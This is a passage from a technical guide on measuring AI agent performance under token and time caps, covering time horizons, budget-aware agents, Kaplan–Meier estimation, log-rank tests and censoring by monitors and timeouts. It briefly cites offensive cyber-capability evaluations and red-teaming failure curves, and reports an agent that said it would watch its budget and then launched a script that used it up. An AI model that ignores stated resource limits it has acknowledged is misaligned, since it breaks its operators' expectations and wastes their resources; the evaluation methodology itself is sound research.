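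### Time horizons under a cap

A time horizon measures an agent's ability by the length of task it can handle, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the evaluation non-profit METR updates as it tests new models, fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

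Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. UK AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task against human time, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's blog post also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rises faster than the fitted exponent allows, so it is a rough guide at best. Because the plot includes only tasks that some agent solved, it omits those that needed more tokens than the largest tested budget, and the true relation may be steeper.

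A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Imagine an agent that solves every task it can afford, where a task of $H$ human hours costs $aH^k$ tokens. With a cap of $b$ tokens, the agent solves everything up to

$$H = (b/a)^{1/k}$$

and nothing longer. Its horizon then depends only on the cap and on how many tokens it uses. A cap 20 times as large would multiply the horizon by 20 if $k = 1$, and by more if $k$ is smaller.

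Real agents gained less than this, but still a lot. When UK AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These horizons grew about sixfold and sevenfold with a budget 20 times as large, so the cap was a major limit on them but not the only one.

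The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's fitted frontier trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The slopes differ because newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so a low cap reduces their measured success more.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the cyber suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, according to the post, success rates are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate". The later figures come from a penalised fit, which can give an estimate even when a model solves nearly every task. Unless the suite has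 grown since, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task.

Horizons from different groups may not refer to the same kind of budget. METR runs each task six times and then checks whether the token budget was sufficient, so it aims for a horizon that the cap doesn't affect. UK AISI deliberately kept a tight cap for its original figures. A well-specified horizon includes both the budget and the success rate. For example, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a horizon from Lyptus Research of about three hours at 50% success with 2 million tokens.

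### The case for a fixed budget

The simplest argument for a single modest budget is cost. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about as many percentage points as the one before but cost up to twice as much. About 8% of tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million cap cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

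Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that still fail. The budget that minimises it can miss much of what a model can do. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench results, DeepSeek v4 Flash cost 1.03 dollars per solved challenge with the 0.80-dollar cap and 1.45 with the 2.10-dollar cap. The rule favours the lower cap, even though its success rate is ten percentage points lower. The extra spending under the higher cap came to about 4.60 dollars per additional solve, which many attackers would be willing to pay.

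joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from METR staff, accepts that benchmark authors have to save money but argues that the resulting scores understate the models. It suggests letting an agent spend until its performance levels off, or until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. By that standard many budgets are small. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, a task might take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

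A fixed budget also makes it easier to compare models over time. UK AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap for this reason, while stating that results under the cap understate what models can do. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at UK AISI gave successive models the same budget of 10 million tokens on the simulated company network. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase that larger token budgets can't explain.

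But this is a reason to use equal budgets, which can still be large. An evaluator can get the score at 2.5 million tokens from longer runs, provided that the agent doesn't adapt to its limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. Testing at only one budget can also give a misleading picture of where a model is strongest. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for other models, ran Kimi K3 with limits of 45 and 180 minutes. The score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and the suite with the highest score at 45 minutes no longer had the highest score at 180.

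Agents with the same token cap can use very different numbers of tokens. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the physical layout of circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A larger budget might help GLM-5.3, but it already used about three times as many tokens as Astra.

Another reason to set a tight cap is to separate models that would otherwise all score near 100%. But if two models can both solve a task and the cap stops only one of them, the difference in their scores measures token use. Harder tasks would separate the models by what they can solve at all, but building such tasks takes time and money.

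A budget may reflect what users will spend. Kassianik and colleagues argue that a security team needs good answers at a reasonable price, and extra spending helped little on defensive work. On questions about recorded attacks, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 6.9. A company buying an agent needs the score at its own budget, but that score is the wrong estimand for a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do.

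### Agents that know their budget

One set of long runs gives the whole success curve only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. Let $Q(b \mid B)$ be the probability of success by $b$ tokens when the agent's limit is $B$. Long runs give $Q(b \mid B)$ for every $b$ up to $B$, with $B$ fixed. Separate runs at each budget give $Q(b \mid b)$. The two always agree at $b = B$, and they agree at every smaller $b$ if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its limit. In a review of capability measures, METR says the methods are comparable only if each run depends on the past and not on expectations about the future.

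Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 million tokens explores for 8 million and then submits a correct answer. Its success curve is zero at 5 million. If it had known its budget was only 5 million, it might have explored less and submitted at 4.5 million. For an agent that paces itself well, a curve from long runs is therefore too low at small budgets. The replay by Kassianik and colleagues largely avoids this problem because the agents did not know their cost limits.

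Knowing the limit doesn't always change behaviour. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a budget of 100. But Claude Opus 5.5 paced itself to the deadline in the aircraft design task described earlier. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five frontier agents to predict during a task how much more budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its skill at predicting this was only about 0.35, so evaluators can't assume that the best agents manage their budgets best.

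Agents can learn to adapt to a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents with rewards that depended on the budget and showed them how much remained. The trained agents succeeded within the limit more often, including at limits not seen in training. When tool calls were limited, however, the number of calls they made still depended much more on task difficulty than on the stated limit. If developers adopt such training widely, curves of success against budget that are derived from long runs will become less reliable.

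Some agents use up their budget even when they know the limit. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens, weighted by type, to build an efficient way of labelling millions of items. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and knew that the run would end when it was gone. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered a complete set of answers. One agent noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that soon used it up.

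Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit, with the limit still stated but no longer enforced. On detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. This may overstate the effect of the limit, because unlucky runs would probably do better on a second attempt even under the same rules. Most of the shortfall had other causes, since 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it labelled items one at a time, and 47 still did after the change.

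An evaluator can check a success curve from long runs by repeating a sample of tasks with a smaller stated limit, such as a quarter of the full one. If the success rate in those runs matches the curve at the same budget, the curve is probably adequate. If the rate is clearly higher, the agent is adapting to its limit, and each budget of interest needs its own runs.

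## The Kaplan–Meier estimator on traces

When runs have different caps, the status of some runs is unknown at larger budgets, as with run C beyond 3 thousand tokens. The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes such a run until it stopped and leaves it out after that. Kaplan and Meier developed the estimator in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) for problems such as medical follow-up and vacuum tube testing.

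### The product-limit formula

Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ be the lengths at which at least one event happened. Let $n_j$ be the number of runs in the risk set just before $t_j$, and $d_j$ the number of events at $t_j$. The survival function is a product of terms $1 - h(t)$, one for each step. The natural estimate of the hazard at $t_j$ is the share of the risk set that had the event, $d_j/n_j$. At all other lengths the estimated hazard is zero and the term is 1, which leaves

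$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, also called the product-limit estimate. It depends on one assumption. The hazard describes all runs that would last to $t_j$, but the log shows only those whose cap was at least $t_j$ as well. The estimate is therefore valid if

$$P(T = t \mid T \ge t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t,\ C \ge t),$$

which means that the runs cut off earlier would have had the same hazard as the runs that stayed. Kaplan and Meier write that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", and it fails if an evaluator stops runs because of how they are going.

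One run can also finish at the same recorded length at which the cap stops another. Kaplan and Meier treat the finish as happening first, so the stopped run is still in the risk set at that length. Such ties are rare when length is measured in tokens but common when it is measured in agent steps.

For the ten invented runs, the event here is finishing, whether the answer is right or wrong. Codes 1 and 2 both count as events, and code 0 is censored. The last column is explained below.

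| Length (thousand tokens) | At risk | Finished | Factor | Survival after | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.800 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.686 | 0.151 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.549 | 0.172 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.411 | 0.176 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.206 | 0.170 |

Survival falls to 0.206 and stays there until 10 thousand tokens. An estimated 79% of runs would finish within 10 thousand tokens if all were allowed that many. Only 60% actually finished.

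We can get the same numbers by redistributing the weight of the censored runs, which shows where the extra 19 points come from. Each run starts with a weight of 0.1. When the cap stops run C, we split its weight equally among the seven runs still going, D to J, so each now weighs 0.114. Run D finishes next, which lowers the curve by 0.114, from 0.800 to 0.686. We likewise split run E's weight among the five runs after it, and run H's between the last two. The method therefore fills in the unknown part of run C with the average outcome of the runs that outlasted it.

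### Equal and unequal caps

If every run has the same cap and nothing else stops a run early, the estimator adds nothing to a simple fraction. No run leaves the risk set before the cap except by having the event, so $n_{j+1} = n_j - d_j$, and each numerator cancels the next denominator:

$$\hat S(t) = \frac{N - d_1}{N} \cdot \frac{N - d_1 - d_2}{N - d_1} \cdots = \frac{\text{runs with no event by } t}{N}.$$

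The mathematics responses of Jiang and colleagues all had the same cap, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate just below the cap equals the truncation rate, 3.4%.

Several studies of language models use Kaplan–Meier curves in this situation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an agent ends an episode by making a claim, and censors every agent that has made none by step 20. Its curves equal the share of agents that had not yet made a claim at each step. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) use such a curve for red-teaming (adversarial safety testing). It shows how the chance of having found a first failure grows with the number of tries, and the maximum number of tries is the same for every test case. The curves present these results well, but there was no bias for the estimator to remove.

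The Kaplan–Meier estimator helps when runs have unequal caps. Kaplan and Meier illustrate this with two batches of items. The first batch of 100 is observed for two years: 70 die in the first year, 15 die in the second, and 15 survive. The second batch of 1,000 is observed for only one year, and 750 die while 250 survive. An evaluator who gave 100 runs a two-hour limit and 1,000 runs a one-hour limit would have data with the same structure.

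Both batches are used to estimate survival through the first year, which is 280/1,100 = 0.255. Only the first batch has data on the second year, and 15 of its 30 first-year survivors also survived the second. The two-year estimate is therefore 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.127. Dropping the 250 survivors of the second batch would give 15/850 = 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result".

The evaluator could also ignore the second batch and use 15/100 = 0.15. This estimate does not assume that the two batches came from the same population, but its standard error is 0.036, compared with 0.024 for the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Almost all of the uncertainty in the Kaplan–Meier estimate comes from the 30 items that entered the second year. Even an unlimited number of one-year tests would reduce its standard error only to 0.023, so an evaluator who wants to know about large budgets needs some long runs.

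The curve ends at the longest observed run. Run J was still going when it reached its cap of 10 thousand tokens, so survival beyond that point could be anything from 0 to 0.206. Because the curve ends there, the estimator can be useless for rare events. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If the chance per response is one in a million and testing stops after ten responses, the estimated curve will almost certainly stay at 1 until it ends. They calculate a lower bound on the number of responses for each prompt instead of estimating the rest of the curve. The bounds are chosen so that the true number is at or above the bound for a set share of prompts, such as 90%.

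### Standard errors and the median

The usual variance estimate is Greenwood's formula, which dates from 1926:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}\big(\hat S(t)\big) = \hat S(t)^2 \sum_{t_j \le t} \frac{d_j}{n_j(n_j - d_j)}.$$

Each term is the relative variance of one factor in the product. The terms are small while many runs are at risk and grow as the risk set shrinks. For the ten runs, the sum rises from 0.182 at 7 thousand tokens to 0.682 at 9 thousand because the last factor comes from only two runs. With equal caps, the sum reduces to $1/(N\hat S) - 1/N$, and the variance becomes the usual variance of a proportion, $\hat S(1 - \hat S)/N$.

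An approximate 95% interval is $\hat S(t)$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 7 thousand tokens this is 0.07 to 0.76. At 9 thousand it is −0.13 to 0.54, and a probability can't be negative. Breheny names this as an important criticism of the simple interval. The course notes of Lindqvist (2021), in *Slides 8*, give an alternative that stays between 0 and 1. With $\hat\sigma^2$ for the sum in Greenwood's formula, its limits are

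$$\hat S(t)^{\exp\{\pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma / \log \hat S(t)\}},$$

or 0.01 to 0.57 at 9 thousand tokens. That is still a very wide interval. Kaplan and Meier suggest expressing the precision as an effective sample size, the number of uncensored runs that would give the same variance. At 9 thousand tokens, the ten runs are worth 5.7.

The median is the first length at which estimated survival is one half or less. For the ten runs it is 7 thousand tokens, while the median recorded length is 5.5 thousand. If the curve stays above one half, the median is undefined and software reports it as missing. This often happens when the event is success. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks within the budget has no median time to success, and collecting more runs under the same budget won't produce one.

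### Restricted mean survival time

The ordinary mean has a similar problem, because it depends on how long the unfinished runs would have lasted. The restricted mean survival time (RMST) avoids this by counting length only up to a chosen limit $\tau$. It is the mean of $\min(T, \tau)$, which equals the area under the survival curve:

$$\text{RMST}(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} \hat S(t)\,dt.$$

For the ten runs and $\tau = 10$, the area consists of seven rectangles:

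$$1.000 + 0.900 + 1.600 + 1.371 + 0.549 + 0.823 + 0.206 = 6.45.$$

This number estimates the average number of tokens, in thousands, that a run would use if every run had a cap of 10 thousand. The mean recorded length is only 5.5, because it counts run C as needing 3 thousand tokens. The mean among the six finished runs is lower still, at 4.8. When all caps equal $\tau$, the RMST equals the mean recorded length.

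Kaplan and Meier also give a variance for this mean. Let $A_j$ be the area under the curve between $t_j$ and $\tau$. The variance is then

$$\sum_{t_j \le \tau} \frac{A_j^2\, d_j}{n_j(n_j - d_j)},$$

which gives a standard error of 1.03 thousand tokens here. Early events matter most, since each of them lowers the whole curve that follows. Kaplan and Meier recommend reporting $\hat S(\tau)$ next to the restricted mean. In this example, 6.45 with 21% of runs unfinished is more informative than 6.45 alone.

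The limit $\tau$ can't be later than the point where the curve ends. *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026) advises choosing $\tau$ in clinical trials so that every group is expected to have patients still at risk. With traces, the group with the lowest caps therefore sets the limit for all groups. The limit is best fixed before looking at the results, because changing it can change which group has the better mean.

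### A test with a shared context window

Nagpal tested the estimator on chatbot conversations from the Helpfulness dataset. In each conversation the last reply was the generation and everything before it was the prompt. Nagpal then applied an artificial context window of 512 tokens, shared by prompt and reply, so replies to long prompts had lower caps. The dataset contains the complete replies, so the estimates can be compared with the true share of replies under 256 tokens:

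| Treatment of cut-off replies | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |
| Count as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Drop | 0.601 | 0.653 |

Counting cut-off runs as complete makes replies look too short. Dropping those runs makes replies look even shorter, because long replies are more likely to hit the cap and the ones that remain are mostly short. In the ten invented runs, the estimated share finished by 6,000 tokens is 45% with Kaplan–Meier, 60% if cut-off runs count as complete, and 67% if they are dropped.

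When cut-off replies count as complete, the error equals the share of replies whose true length exceeded 256 tokens but whose cap was 256 or lower. By this calculation, the share was 3.6% in the training split and 10.7% in the test split, which would explain why both simple treatments did much worse on the test split.

Kaplan–Meier was the most accurate in both splits, but it was slightly low in each, by 0.011 and 0.025. Nagpal gives no intervals for these estimates, so the errors could be due to chance. They could also mean that long conversations tend to end with shorter replies. Replies with low caps would then have finished sooner than the replies the estimator uses in their place, and the cap would not be fully independent of length.

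### The log-rank test

The log-rank test is the standard method for comparing two groups of runs, such as runs with two different prompts. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, an early guide to the method, says the term's origins are "not worth understanding; it's just a name".

The test goes through the event lengths one at a time. Suppose that just before $t_j$ there are $n_{1j}$ runs at risk in group 1 and $n_{2j}$ in group 2, with $n_j$ in total, and that $d_j$ of them have the event. If the two groups have the same hazard, each run at risk is equally likely to be one of those $d_j$. The expected number of events in group 1 and its variance are

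$$E_j = d_j\,\frac{n_{1j}}{n_j}, \qquad V_j = d_j\,\frac{n_{1j}}{n_j}\,\frac{n_{2j}}{n_j}\,\frac{n_j - d_j}{n_j - 1}.$$

Let $O$ be the number of events actually observed in group 1. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{O - \sum_j E_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j V_j}},$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose runs A, B, D, E and G used a new prompt and the other five used the old one. At 1 thousand tokens, five of the ten runs at risk have the new prompt, so the expected number of finishes among new-prompt runs is 0.5. The expected number is 4/9 at 2 thousand, 3/7 at 4 thousand, 1/5 at 6 thousand, 1/4 at 7 thousand, and zero at 9 thousand, because no run with the new prompt is left. These add up to 1.82 expected finishes, compared with 4 observed. The variances add up to 1.09, so $Z = 2.18/1.04 = 2.09$, with a p-value of 0.04. This is weak evidence that the new prompt makes runs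 finish sooner, and the normal approximation is rough with so few runs.

If both groups attempted the same tasks, it is better to calculate the observed and expected counts within each task and then add them up. Otherwise runs on hard tasks, which stay in the risk set longest, are compared with runs on easy ones.

The log-rank test adds up signed differences, so an early advantage and a later disadvantage can cancel. It is most powerful when one hazard is a constant multiple of the other. For a treatment whose benefit faded with time, *Strong Simultaneous Inference* (the trial-methods study above) found that an RMST-based test had a power of 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the limit, compared with 0.68 to 0.83 for the log-rank test with the same limits. The RMST-based test had a much smaller advantage over a log-rank test that used all the follow-up, so the choice between these two tests is often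 less important than having enough runs.

### Robot policies and curves that cross

Crossing curves also complicate rankings. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four AI models that turn camera images into robot movements. Each model controlled a robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and a human operator did the same task by remote control. The event is a successful placement. An episode contains several placements, and the clock restarts after each one.

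Arkhangelskiy censors an attempt if time runs out, since the robot might have succeeded later. If the robot loses an object outside the workspace or triggers a safety stop, Arkhangelskiy assigns the attempt an infinite event time. Such attempts stay in the risk set permanently, so the success curve levels off below 100%. Censoring them would have meant assuming that they could still succeed as often as the others.

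This design has two small weaknesses. First, a failed attempt stays in the risk set even after its episode's time limit would have removed it, which makes late success look slightly too rare. Methods for competing events avoid this. Second, slow placements early in an episode leave less time for the last one, so censoring isn't fully independent of the robot's performance.

The table gives four summaries of the same curves for the three best models. The RMST has a limit of 240 seconds, and a hard failure counts as the full 240. The human operator's RMST was 10.5 seconds. Relative speed is the human's RMST divided by the model's, averaged over the four objects.

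| Model | RMST (seconds) | Relative speed | Placed within 30 seconds | Chance of beating a human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 | 13.3% | 51% | 9.5% |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 | 13.8% | 47% | 10.0% |
| ACT | 100.9 | 10.5% | 44% | 13.4% |

Each of the three models comes first on at least one measure. The order of GR00T and OpenPI is probably noise, since the 95% intervals for their RMSTs are almost identical (69 to 86 and 69 to 87 seconds). But ACT's rank changes because it makes more very fast placements than the other two and then falls behind, so its curve crosses theirs. The human is about seven times faster than any model, so only very fast placements can beat a human time, and the comparison with human times leaves out the part of the curve where ACT is slow. When Arkhangelskiy compared the models' times directly, ACT beat each of the other two in about half of the comparisons.

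The right measure depends on the application, and no statistical rule can decide it. A warehouse that needs thousands of placements should use the RMST. For a language model under a tight budget, success within that budget may matter more than the average. Plotting the full curves lets readers see where the order changes.

Arkhangelskiy recommends testing for a difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two curves, which can detect a difference even when the curves cross. In repeated samples of 25 to 30 episodes per object, it separated ACT from each of the other two at least 80% of the time. Tests on the RMST or on success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that rate for any of the three close pairs. These rates are probably too high, because the samples came from the same data that showed the differences. With 30 episodes per object, the test separated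 GR00T from OpenPI in 63% of samples, but on the full data it found no significant difference between them (p = 0.12).

### Resampling by episode or task

Greenwood's formula and the standard log-rank test treat observations as independent. Placements in the same episode are not independent, because they share the same starting object positions, lighting and camera view. Arkhangelskiy therefore calculates intervals with a bootstrap over whole episodes. Each round draws episodes at random with replacement, keeps all placements from every episode drawn, and recalculates the curve and its summaries. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 rounds forms the interval.

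An episode has about 4.4 placements on average. Arkhangelskiy estimates that their shared conditions reduce the effective number of observations by a factor of 2.25, so an episode provides only about as much information as two independent placements.

The study's log-rank tests, which Arkhangelskiy includes as a check, don't seem to allow for this. After correction for six comparisons, they give p-values of 0.001 for GR00T against ACT and 0.004 for OpenPI against ACT. Applying the factor of 2.25 to the tests raises the p-values to roughly 0.07 and 0.15. These figures are only approximate because the factor was estimated for a different test, but they show how much counting related observations as separate ones can overstate certainty.

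In evaluations of language models, the related observations are usually repeated runs of the same task. Jiang and colleagues keep all responses to a question together when they divide their data for training and testing. Intervals can be computed in a similar way, by resampling whole tasks with all of their runs. The FrontierMath tests described earlier had twelve tasks with five runs each, for a total of 60 runs. If the task almost entirely determines the outcome, these carry only about as much information as 12 independent runs, and an interval that treats them as 60 will be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

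Resampling tasks is right for claims about tasks of the same kind in general. For a claim about only those twelve tasks, the evaluator should keep all twelve in every round and resample the runs within each task.

Even separate runs sometimes affect each other. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures how long agents wait for a larger reward, compares modes of communication between them, and uses Greenwood's formula for its confidence intervals. Those intervals are probably too narrow where agents can influence each other's decision to give in, and resampling whole groups of agents would be safer.

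## Stopping rules that depend on how a run is going

The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses longer runs to fill in the missing part of run C. This works if the cap did not depend on how run C was going. If a monitor had stopped run C because it looked hopeless, the estimator would assign run C the prospects of runs that were doing better.

### Independent censoring

Censoring is independent if the runs that a rule stops at some point have the same future risk of the event as the runs that continue. This only has to hold between comparable runs. Let $X$ be the task and $K_t$ whatever the log shows about the run by step $t$, such as the number of failed tests. The assumption is then

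$$P(C = t \mid C \ge t,\ T = s,\ X,\ K_t) = P(C = t \mid C \ge t,\ T > t,\ X,\ K_t) \quad \text{for every } s > t.$$

The chance of a stop may depend on the task $X$ and the log so far $K_t$, but given these, it must not depend on the unseen event time $s$. A single Kaplan–Meier curve for a whole benchmark ignores $X$ and $K_t$, so it needs the chance of a stop to be independent of $s$ even without conditioning on them.

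Evaluators can't confirm the assumption from the log, which doesn't show what the stopped runs would have done. *Survival Analysis Part IV*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that informative censoring is difficult to identify. Doctors may not know why a patient disappeared, but evaluators usually chose the stopping rule themselves, so they can check what information it uses.

### Fixed limits and timeouts

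A limit of 30 steps for every run of a task uses no information about the run, so the censoring is independent given the task. (An agent that knows the limit may still pace itself differently.)

A context window shared by the prompt and the answer is also harmless for single answers to the same prompt, because the prompt's length sets the cap before the model writes anything. An agent's window also fills up with tool output. An agent that keeps triggering long error messages runs out of room after fewer steps than one whose commands work, so the censoring is informative if the analysis counts steps. The summaries that McFadyen and colleagues used for long conversations avoid this problem.

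Wall-clock timeouts are harder to judge. *AlphaDiana* (2026) notes that elapsed time includes model-serving delays, agent software overhead and the time tools take. If a busy server slows runs at random, the timeout acts like a random token cap, and the censoring is independent. The censoring becomes informative when the agent's own slow commands use up the time. A timeout can also bias a comparison if the evaluator runs one model at a busy hour and another at a quiet one. Running the models in random order prevents this bias.

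*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks described earlier, and found that timeouts accounted for more than half of failed attempts. With GPT-5.4, two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) differed by 20 percentage points, and a longer time limit closed the gap. In *AlphaDiana*, by contrast, the limits were so generous that the treatment of timeouts hardly matters. It rescored finished attempts at 17 lower time caps, and in 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one lower cap kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits in version 4.0 after running the tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory.

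### Easy and hard tasks under different caps

Caps fixed in advance can still cause informative censoring if they differ between tasks. In this invented example, an agent has a 50% chance per hour of solving an easy task and a 10% chance per hour of solving a hard one. Of 100 easy runs, 80 are capped at one hour and 20 at two hours. All 100 hard runs are capped at two hours.

| Tasks | Solved in hour 1 | Stopped after hour 1 | Enter hour 2 | Solved in hour 2 | Estimated success within 2 hours |
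|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 75% |
| Hard | 10 | 0 | 90 | 9 | 19% |
| Pooled | 60 | 40 | 100 | 14 | 40% |

The separate estimates are correct, and their average is 47%. The pooled Kaplan–Meier estimate is $1 - 0.70 \times 0.86$, or 40%. It is too low because it treats the 40 stopped easy runs like the runs that continued, 90% of which were on hard tasks. If the hard tasks had the short caps instead, the pooled estimate would be too high, at about 58%.

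The repair is to estimate a curve $\hat S_x(t)$ for each task or group of similar tasks, and then average the curves using each group's share $w_x$ of the benchmark:

$$\hat S(t) = \sum_x w_x\,\hat S_x(t).$$

Statisticians call this standardisation. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring*, a study of a heart-disease trial, describes it as consistent when censoring is independent within groups defined at the start.

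Standardisation requires some runs from every group at the longer limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task its own time limit, in some cases only 10 minutes, and Buchanan and colleagues report that contributors based these limits on their own resource use. Every run of a 10-minute task stopped by 10 minutes, so reweighting cannot show what would have happened later. A success curve for the whole benchmark must end at 10 minutes unless the evaluator reruns the short tasks with more time.

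### Loop detectors and monitors

McFadyen and colleagues use a repetition guard, which stops an agent that keeps giving the same answer. After each submission, the guard looks back over the latest consecutive turns in which the agent did nothing but submit. If there are at least three, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the submissions mean the same thing, and the run ends if they do. (On FrontierMath, the guard also allows other tool calls between submissions.)

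On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, 49.5% of runs ended with a correct answer, the guard stopped 46.2%, and 4.2% ran out of tokens. The guard stopped agents that repeated an answer after learning it was wrong. These agents were probably much less likely to succeed later than agents still trying new ideas, so treating the stopped runs as independently censored would greatly overstate eventual success. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives 49.5%, the success rate of the model and guard together.

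Without feedback, a run continues after a correct answer, so the guard may stop an agent that is repeating that answer. In that case the agent has already succeeded, and nothing is censored. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the judge's reliability may vary across benchmarks. They applied the guard afterwards to some runs it had missed, and those runs could show how often an agent succeeds after the point where the guard would have stopped it.

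A monitor that stops runs that look likely to fail violates the assumption of independent censoring by design. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 40 would succeed if left to finish. Early on, the monitor stops 50 of the 60 that would fail and 4 of the 40 that would succeed. Of the 46 runs that remain, 36 succeed. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 36%, slightly below the true 40%. Treating them as censored gives 36/46, or 78%.

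Real monitors stop some runs that would have succeeded, but at modest rates. Lin and colleagues stopped a run as soon as the agent predicted that it could not finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Some monitors explicitly limit the share of successful runs they wrongly stop, which lets us bound the success rate without the monitor. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activations and sets thresholds so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, survives every check. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) similarly fixes the share of successful coding runs that its monitor may wrongly stop. If at least a share $r$ of successful runs survives and the observed success rate is $p_{\text{obs}}$, the rate without the monitor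 lies between $p_{\text{obs}}$ and $p_{\text{obs}}/r$. In the example above, $r = 0.9$ gives 36% to 40%. This range is reliable only if the tasks resemble those used to set the thresholds.

The signal a monitor uses affects how informative its stops are. Ruan and colleagues could predict failure from the first round of interaction. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of uncertainty had limited value for early prediction on long research tasks, because confidence differed between right and wrong runs mainly at the end. A monitor with a weak signal stops runs more nearly at random, which makes the censoring less informative but also ends more runs that would have succeeded.

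### Parser failures and crashes

A parser failure occurs when an agent writes a command that the evaluation software can't read. If users will run the agent with the same software, this is a real failure and the run is not censored. If the evaluation is meant to measure what the model could do with a more lenient parser, the run is censored. The censoring is informative, because malformed output may be a sign that the agent was struggling.

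How to treat a crash depends on its cause. A power cut in the data centre is unrelated to how the run was going, but a crash because the agent filled the disk may be related. Evaluators often rerun crashed attempts. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, retries an attempt up to three times if it hits a model provider's limits, and keeps the first complete one. It excludes other infrastructure failures and reports how many there were.

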